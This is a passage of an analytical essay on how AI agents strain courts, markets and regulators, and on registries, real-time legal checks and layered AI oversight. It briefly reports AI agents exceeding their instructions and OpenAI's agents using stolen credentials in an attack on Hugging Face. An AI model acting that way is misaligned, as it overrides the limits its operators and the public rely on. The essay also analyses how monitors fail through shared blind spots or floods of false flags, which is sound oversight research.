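The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, because the total grew so much.

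### What courts have tried

Courts can punish people who file false material. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing invented cases. Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered a former employee of the supermarket chain Aldi to pay A$1,230 towards his opponent's costs, because he relied on AI-written arguments when he should have known his claim would fail. Lawyers have reputations and licences to protect, so sanctions probably deter them fairly well, but somebody suing for the first time may never have heard of these sanctions. The court also has to read the filing before it can punish anyone.

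Some courts require people to disclose that they used AI. In March, Hatcher published a draft rule of this kind for the Fair Work Commission in *President's statement* (2026). The final guidance took effect on 20 October 2026 and covers all documents in a case, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026). Disclosure helps staff decide which documents to check more carefully, but it doesn't reduce the number of documents. It will become less useful as more people use AI, because almost every document will have the label.

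A higher fee would discourage some filings, but it would deter people with strong claims for small sums before people with weak claims for large ones. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file. A tenant with a 90% chance of recovering a $400 deposit can expect $360, so it isn't worth suing for the deposit alone. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $20,000 can expect $1,000 and has good reason to try.

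A deposit that the court returned if the claim survived a first review would work better. With a $200 deposit, a person whose claim had a 90% chance of surviving would expect to lose $20, while someone whose claim had a 10% chance would expect to lose $180. But some people don't have $200 to spare, and a chatbot may convince others that their weak claims are strong.

Courts have also restricted individual litigants. The judge in the Minnesota case ordered that any further documents from the man would be "shredded without any additional notice". An Australian bill of June 2026 would let the Fair Work Commission stop people who repeatedly bring baseless claims from bringing more (Rose, 2026, *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*). Such orders can stop the most prolific litigants but would not prevent most of the new filings. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of complaints with strong signs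 of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before.

A limit on the number or length of documents in each case would affect everyone but still let people sue. It would also replace a limit that the effort of preparing documents used to impose. Writing by hand did not stop the man in Minnesota from filing a hopeless case, but it probably kept him from adding 50 documents to it. If such limits had held docket entries per case at their old level, entries per court from self-represented cases would have risen by about 87% instead of 158%. But a complicated case may need more documents than the limit allows, so judges would have to grant exceptions and spend time on the requests.

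British Columbia's Court of Appeal has also warned litigants that its time is limited. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, reports that Justice Susan Griffin described this as an access-to-justice problem. A judge who spends hours on irrelevant AI-written material has less time for other people waiting for a decision.

Courts could instead add capacity. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the permanent judges, or letting judges use AI. The Australian bill would let the Fair Work Commission decide some matters from the documents, without a hearing. This would save time, but the commission could not ask the person at a hearing what happened, and the outcome would depend more on written arguments, which a chatbot can now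 produce for anyone.

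## Does competence developed among humans fail among machines?

Courts, stock exchanges and volunteer programmers do very different work, yet software that acts quickly or in large numbers has strained the safeguards of all three. If these failures share a cause, knowing it could help regulators predict which safeguards will fail next. The most likely shared cause is that these institutions became good at handling people, and software behaves differently.

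The argument that competence developed among humans can fail among machines is sound. It gives regulators good reason to test old safeguards on fast agents before relying on them, but it does not show that any particular safeguard will fail.

### The argument

1. Institutions mostly keep rules that worked in past cases and drop rules that failed.
2. In those cases, people acted at human speed, actions cost them time and money, and they differed from each other.
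3. Past cases therefore did not test the rules outside that range.
4. Machine-speed agents act outside it.
5. A rule's past success is therefore weak evidence that it will work on machine-speed agents.

Suppose an official wonders whether a thirty-day notice period works at any speed or only when the other side consists of people. It has worked in 1,000 cases, all involving people. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this record on her opinion:

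Odds after the record = odds before × (chance of the record if the rule works at any speed ÷ chance of the record if it works only on people)

Both chances are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. Another 1,000 successes with people would not help her, but one trial with fast software might.

Real records are a little more informative, because people don't always act at the same speed. Regulators learned something about speed from human depositors, whose run on Silicon Valley Bank was about eight times as fast as the one on Continental Illinois. But regulators would still be guessing if they used those runs to predict one that lasts ten minutes.

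### Are institutions selected or designed?

The idea that institutions keep what works comes largely from economics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that a firm can succeed without knowing why. Nobody can tell in advance which decision will bring the highest profit, but firms that happen to make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear. A survivor only has to do better than its actual rivals, which may all be badly run.

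Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look wise although they were lucky. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, while those who had done well run out, even though they are no worse at travelling than before.

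The example also depends on variety, because the new petrol is useful only if somebody is already on that road. If every country copied the same banking rules, nobody could learn from experience that a different set worked better.

Long survival can come from luck rather than skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian writes that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand. The share still playing after n tosses is roughly √(2 ÷ πn), which gives slightly fewer pairs, about 80 and 8.

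A rule's age is weak evidence that it works unless we know how many similar rules people tried and how often events tested them. The US market-wide circuit breaker was about 22 years old at the time of the 2010 flash crash, but it had halted trading on only one day.

Economists have drawn different lessons from Alchian. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of his early work, notes that evolutionary economists see his paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it for defending the assumption that firms maximise profits. On the mainstream reading, surviving firms act roughly as if they had calculated the best course, so old practices deserve considerable trust. Alchian's example of the coin-tossers suggests they deserve less, because firms can also survive by luck.

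Courts and regulators don't face the test that Alchian describes, in which firms that keep losing money close. A court with a poor procedure usually keeps its budget. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) fits public bodies somewhat better. In their account, firms run on routines that persist much as genes do, but they also search for new ones when results disappoint. A regulator can search for new routines too, even though no competitor can put it out of business.

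In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) combines design and selection, describing institutions as "humanly devised" and saying that they "evolve incrementally". In a list of propositions about institutional change, North attributes change to the continuous interaction between institutions and the organisations that compete under them, but adds that existing institutions make most change gradual and dependent on earlier choices.

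North doubts that the result is usually good. Most economies in history failed to produce rules that led to lasting growth. The bazaars of North Africa and the Middle East, for example, have survived for thousands of years without published prices or fully standard weights. A trader there earns money by knowing more than the customer, so he has little reason to make information easier to find.

Both design and selection therefore shape institutions, but selection often removes only the worst rules. An old institution's survival is thus weak evidence that it is competent, and even weaker evidence that it can handle something new.

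A recently designed rule should be judged more by whether its designers foresaw the right dangers than by whether it has a long record. When the SEC wrote the Market Access Rule, for example, it had already considered a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, so it designed the rule with speed in mind. The argument that competence developed among humans fails among machines applies best to habits that nobody calculated, such as giving software makers 90 days to fix a flaw or closing failed banks on a Friday.

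### Why speed removes the chance to improvise

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why some systems leave people no time to correct mistakes. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack. A chemical plant is tightly coupled because a reaction continues while the staff decide what to do. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class or move it to the next week.

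Perrow was most worried about systems that are also complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't immediately see. He thought such systems would sometimes have serious accidents no matter how careful people were.

When something goes wrong in a loosely coupled system, people can often invent a remedy afterward, but in a tightly coupled system the remedy has to be built in beforehand. Machine-speed agents tighten the coupling because they leave almost no time between steps. In March 2020, CME staff could still halt futures trading by hand, but only because everyone had seen that a halt was likely.

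An institution's record reflects its staff as well as its rules. Suppose a bank's payment rules handle 90% of unusual cases correctly, and employees notice and fix nine in ten of the rest. The bank then fails in only 1% of these cases. If the cases arrive too fast for employees to step in, it fails in 10%, although the rules are the same. Anyone who judged the rules by the bank's earlier record would have underestimated their failure rate tenfold.

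Improvisation can also do harm. Knight Capital's staff spread the fault to seven more servers when they tried to repair it. Perrow saw a dilemma in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people who are free to try unexpected remedies, while tight coupling requires people who immediately follow a plan. He also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complex. The automatic pauses at many trading firms may be an example, since they left the market short of buyers in 2010.

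Other researchers have found Perrow too pessimistic. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control describe organisations that run dangerous, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, partly because their crews train constantly. But crews can rehearse only for failures that someone has thought of.

### Institutions learn from failures

One reply to the argument is that institutions can change the rules they inherited. US exchanges changed their circuit breakers after the flash crash, and the new ones halted trading as designed in March 2020. Institutions can therefore learn, but they need the right kind of failure to learn from.

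A failure leads to improvement only if somebody survives it and can apply the lesson. In the 2010 flash crash, share prices recovered within an afternoon, which left regulators and exchanges free to spend months on an inquiry. A bank that fails can't use what it learned, but other banks can. If they all fail together, far fewer people have the money and time to improve anything.

People also have to notice the failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a system that makes small errors in many separate cases can go unnoticed for years. Blycha and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of automated decisions harming many people. The scheme checked welfare payments against averaged annual income. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she claimed benefits. She would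 see only her own puzzling letter, and someone had to compare many such letters to recognise the pattern.

Finally, the conditions that caused the failure have to recur, or nobody can tell whether the repair works. A safeguard that works only half the time has a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row, so five successes are fairly good evidence that it works more than half the time. If a crisis tests it once every ten years, gathering this evidence takes 50 years.

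A rule based on what AI agents can do today may be out of date when it takes effect. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, mentions a benchmark on which the length of task that AI can complete had doubled about every seven months. The US circuit breakers took 756 days to replace. If a new rule took as long to prepare and that rate of doubling continued, agents could complete tasks about 12 times as long by the time the rule came into force. METR, which runs the benchmark, has since reported faster growth. However, the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

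In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that adaptation could fall further behind technological change. They consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Human decision-making would probably not speed up as much. If events also moved ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They accept that AI could help with many of the resulting problems, but some decisions may have to be made before that help is good enough.

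*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is more about institutions' motivation than about how much time they have. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and customers, so they have a reason to respond when people complain. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and an institution could stop learning from harm to people even if it had plenty of time. Kulveit and colleagues also warn, in a passage that *Superintelligence and Law* quotes, that the legal system could become incomprehensible to humans.

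Both arguments depend on forecasts of much more capable AI, and neither gives a way to measure how far a particular institution has fallen behind. Regulators can also learn before a disaster by investigating near misses, running drills and testing rules in simulated markets. US regulators approved price limits for overnight share trading before that trading began on the exchanges. But those limits extended a familiar kind of rule to a new part of the day, which is much easier than designing rules for agents whose behaviour nobody has yet observed.

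### Slow institutions also hold AI back

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and other inventions did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. If they are right, moving slowly partly protects institutions, because an AI agent can't overwhelm a hospital that hasn't yet given it access.

Bryan makes a similar case with farming. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen electric light in his kitchen and a motor vehicle to take him to market, but the tractor and the electric water pump mattered much more. The tractor needed new ploughs, mechanics, larger farms and grain silos before it could transform farming. Bryan expects the most valuable uses of AI agents to need similar changes. For example, an agent might negotiate a 20,000-page contract, but a company would still have to decide who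 could sign a document that no human could fully understand.

Bryan's account also suggests that slow institutions hold back only the uses of AI that require someone's permission. Chatbots spread very quickly because a worker can try one without changing anything else in the company. Nobody needs permission to write a public comment, draft a lawsuit or search open-source code for flaws, and AI has already strained safeguards in these areas. By contrast, trading and moving company deposits require access that firms control, and the dangers there are still mostly hypothetical.

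Requiring permission may also limit the use of AI agents less than it seems to. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already contain AI agents that nobody in charge has approved, though they give no figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect uneven change, with some institutions under pressure now and others not for many years.

### Crises came before machines

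Banks failed and markets crashed long before computers existed, and fishers in Maine depleted the state's sea urchins with boats and diving gear. Institutions can fail among humans, so software is not necessarily the cause of a failure that involves it.

This objection is right about many cases, including Knight Capital and OpenAI, where staff missed or dismissed early warnings. We can test it by imagining the same event at human speed. If a slow clerk had made Knight's mistaken trades, staff would still have overlooked the warning e-mails, but they would have had time to stop the clerk before the loss grew large.

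The argument holds even if institutions were imperfect, as long as their successes came from human cases. A more serious challenge is that some of those cases involved corporations and governments, which are much more powerful than any individual. *Superintelligence and Law* points out that the law has dealt with both for centuries, and it calls the results mixed. Lawmakers did eventually invent ways to register companies, sue them and hold their directors accountable.

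Corporations offer encouraging evidence that human institutions can govern very large actors, but not that they can govern very fast ones. A company with 100,000 employees still acts through people who need time to decide, can refuse an order and may fear prison. Creating a second company of that size is also expensive, whereas an operator can copy an AI agent for little more than the cost of running it.

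### Giving every agent an owner

If old safeguards can't be trusted to work unchanged, people can try to restore the conditions those safeguards relied on, such as knowing who is responsible. North observes that people cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past behaviour and are few in number. An agent that its operator can copy or rename at will undermines all three.

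Medieval merchants had a milder version of this problem when they sent someone abroad with a cargo. Some sent relatives. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean shared information about dishonest agents and refused to deal with them. As trade grew beyond such communities, it came to rely on notaries, standard weights and merchant courts.

Legal identity is an invention. Hadfield and Koh note that the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BCE to make taxation and conscription easier. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. AI agents have no comparable system. Hadfield and Koh suggest that any agent that makes contracts could be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does.

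They also explain why this is hard to reconcile with existing law. Few legal systems make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an employer is usually liable only for what an employee does within the scope of the job. That scope is unclear if the owner's only instruction to the agent was to make $1 million.

Blycha and colleagues partly answer this by noting that negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. After several published cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, a company can hardly claim it never imagined that its own agent might do so. This argument is persuasive for familiar kinds of harm, such as deleted files, but less so for harm that no agent has caused before.

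The law could also treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court can seize. But if an agent owns $1,000 and causes $1 million of damage, its victims recover almost nothing, so lawmakers would also have to require insurance or much larger assets. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that punishment might not deter an AI agent, whose motives may differ greatly from a person's. An owner who has to pay for the damage at least has a financial reason to prevent it.

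A register can also store an agent's history. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that are hard to forge. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent has completed 500 sales honestly. The agent could then show the statement to a new customer, whose software would check the signature. A regulator could revoke credentials after misconduct, and the law could forbid people to deal with unregistered agents.

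Deciding how long to keep such records is difficult. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should exclude an agent permanently. They also mention research suggesting that long records can lead customers to choose only a few established agents, which would make it hard for better newcomers to get started.

Some services need to know only that each account belongs to a different human. Tomašev and colleagues describe "proof of personhood", such as a scan of a person's iris. Such a check would have stopped one student from submitting 7.7 million comments on net neutrality under invented names. But many people would reasonably object to having an eye scanned before they could write to their government. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could reduce the problem, because it lets someone prove a fact, such as living in a particular town, without revealing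 anything else.

Registration works best on agents that need permission to enter. A bank can refuse an agent that has no credential, but an agent that breaks in won't show one. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials during the attack on Hugging Face, so a register would not have identified them unless it also recorded which machines they ran on. Even with such a register, Hugging Face would still have needed ordinary security.

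### Linking agents to the law in real time

Blycha and colleagues propose tying each agent to an identified legal person and to a digital legal document. Software would check the agent's actions against that document as they happen, going beyond a register that people consult after something has gone wrong.

Suppose a restaurant authorises an agent to buy up to $10,000 of food a month from approved suppliers. If the agent tries to spend $12,000 or use another supplier, a check can block the order before any money moves. The restaurant could also revoke the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues compare revocation to a kill switch.

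This would probably work well for limits on money, time and permitted partners. A duty to act reasonably is much harder to turn into a check that software can apply in a fraction of a second, because judges often disagree about what is reasonable. Blycha and colleagues list agents outside the system as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question, so the proposal is best seen as a design to test.

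Litigation is a slower route. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. A real-time link showing whose agents they were would have added little here, because everyone already knew. The court has to decide what precautions OpenAI owed the public, and no register can settle that question.

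### Oversight at machine speed

If agents act too fast for people to oversee, the overseers can use AI too. Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. Automated overseers monitor all activity, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious. An automated adjudicator then gathers evidence and can temporarily freeze an account or transaction. People decide only the most complex, unusual or important cases, using records that nobody can secretly alter.

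The design addresses both speed and capacity, but its value depends heavily on the error rate. In a market with a million transactions an hour, 100 of them fraudulent, an overseer that caught 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest transactions would flag about 1,090 transactions an hour. Only 90 of those, or 8%, would be fraudulent. If the adjudicator froze every flagged transaction, it would hold up about 11 honest transactions for each fraud it stopped.

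Human reviewers can also run out of time. If the adjudicator settles 95% of the flags, about 55 an hour reach people. If each takes half an hour to review, the market needs 27 or 28 reviewers on duty at all times. An attacker could overwhelm them by making thousands of harmless transactions look suspicious, much as a program can lock every customer out of a bank by entering wrong passwords.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also suggest partly separating agents from the ordinary economy. Agents could trade with each other in their own currency, with some human oversight where it is exchanged for ordinary money. They could then act at full speed inside this "sandbox", while human-speed safeguards protected its boundary.

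Such a sandbox is attractive because people would not have to follow every transaction. But a sealed sandbox would be useless to outsiders, and every opening lets some problems through. If agents lost confidence in their currency, they might all try to exchange it at once, causing a bank run at the one point where the safeguards were slow. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that no single company or government can create the separation alone, since agents can trade elsewhere.

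### Overseers with the same faults

An automated overseer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 5% of cases, and the overseer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, harmful actions get through in 0.5% of cases. Now suppose both run on the same model, and half of the agent's harmful actions come from a blind spot they share. The overseer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so harmful actions get through in 2.75% of cases, more than five times as often.

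*Superintelligence and Law* predicts that a few base models will support most legal AI. The agent that drafts a law and the agent that interprets it in court might then have the same biases, leading to what the paper calls a "legal monoculture". An overseer from a different company may not solve this problem, because Ross and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resemble each other in simulated trading, regardless of who made them. A simple spending limit is less flexible than an AI overseer but far less likely to fail in the same way as the agent.

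AI could also help write the rules for AI. *Superintelligence and Law* gives the example of the document Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. Its acknowledged authors include several Claude models, which often supplied first drafts at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's employees could change the text. The danger would be greater if agents drafted or enforced public rules that applied to themselves, such as rules on online payments, and few people could check the result.

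### The price of faster law

Rules that change at machine speed may no longer work as law for people. *Superintelligence and Law* describes several ways this could happen. New rules could replace old ones before anyone had read them, judgments could rest on reasoning that humans can't follow, and standards of care could become so demanding that only software could meet them. If a city's parking rules changed every minute in response to traffic, a driver could park legally and be breaking the rules before she reached the shop. Even if AI applied rules more consistently than people do, that would be little help to people who couldn't find out what the rules were.

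Penalties that are reasonable under human policing can also become excessive under automated enforcement, because lawmakers set many of them knowing that officials detect only a fraction of offences. Suppose a driver goes slightly over the speed limit 200 times a year and is caught once, with a fine of $150. If cameras and agents detected every offence, she would owe $30,000. To keep her annual total at $150, the fine would have to fall to 75 cents.

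Near-total enforcement would still carry some dangers if fines were lower. *Superintelligence and Law* argues that it could prevent civil disobedience and punish people before they had a chance to challenge an unjust law in court. It would also give great power to whoever controlled the agents, whether a company that ignored profitable offences or a government that wanted to silence its critics.

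These drawbacks are smallest when an automated system can only delay an action briefly. A wrongly frozen payment is usually easy to release if a person reviews it soon. Permanent penalties, such as taking away a licence, rarely need a decision within seconds, so there is little reason to give up a human hearing for them.
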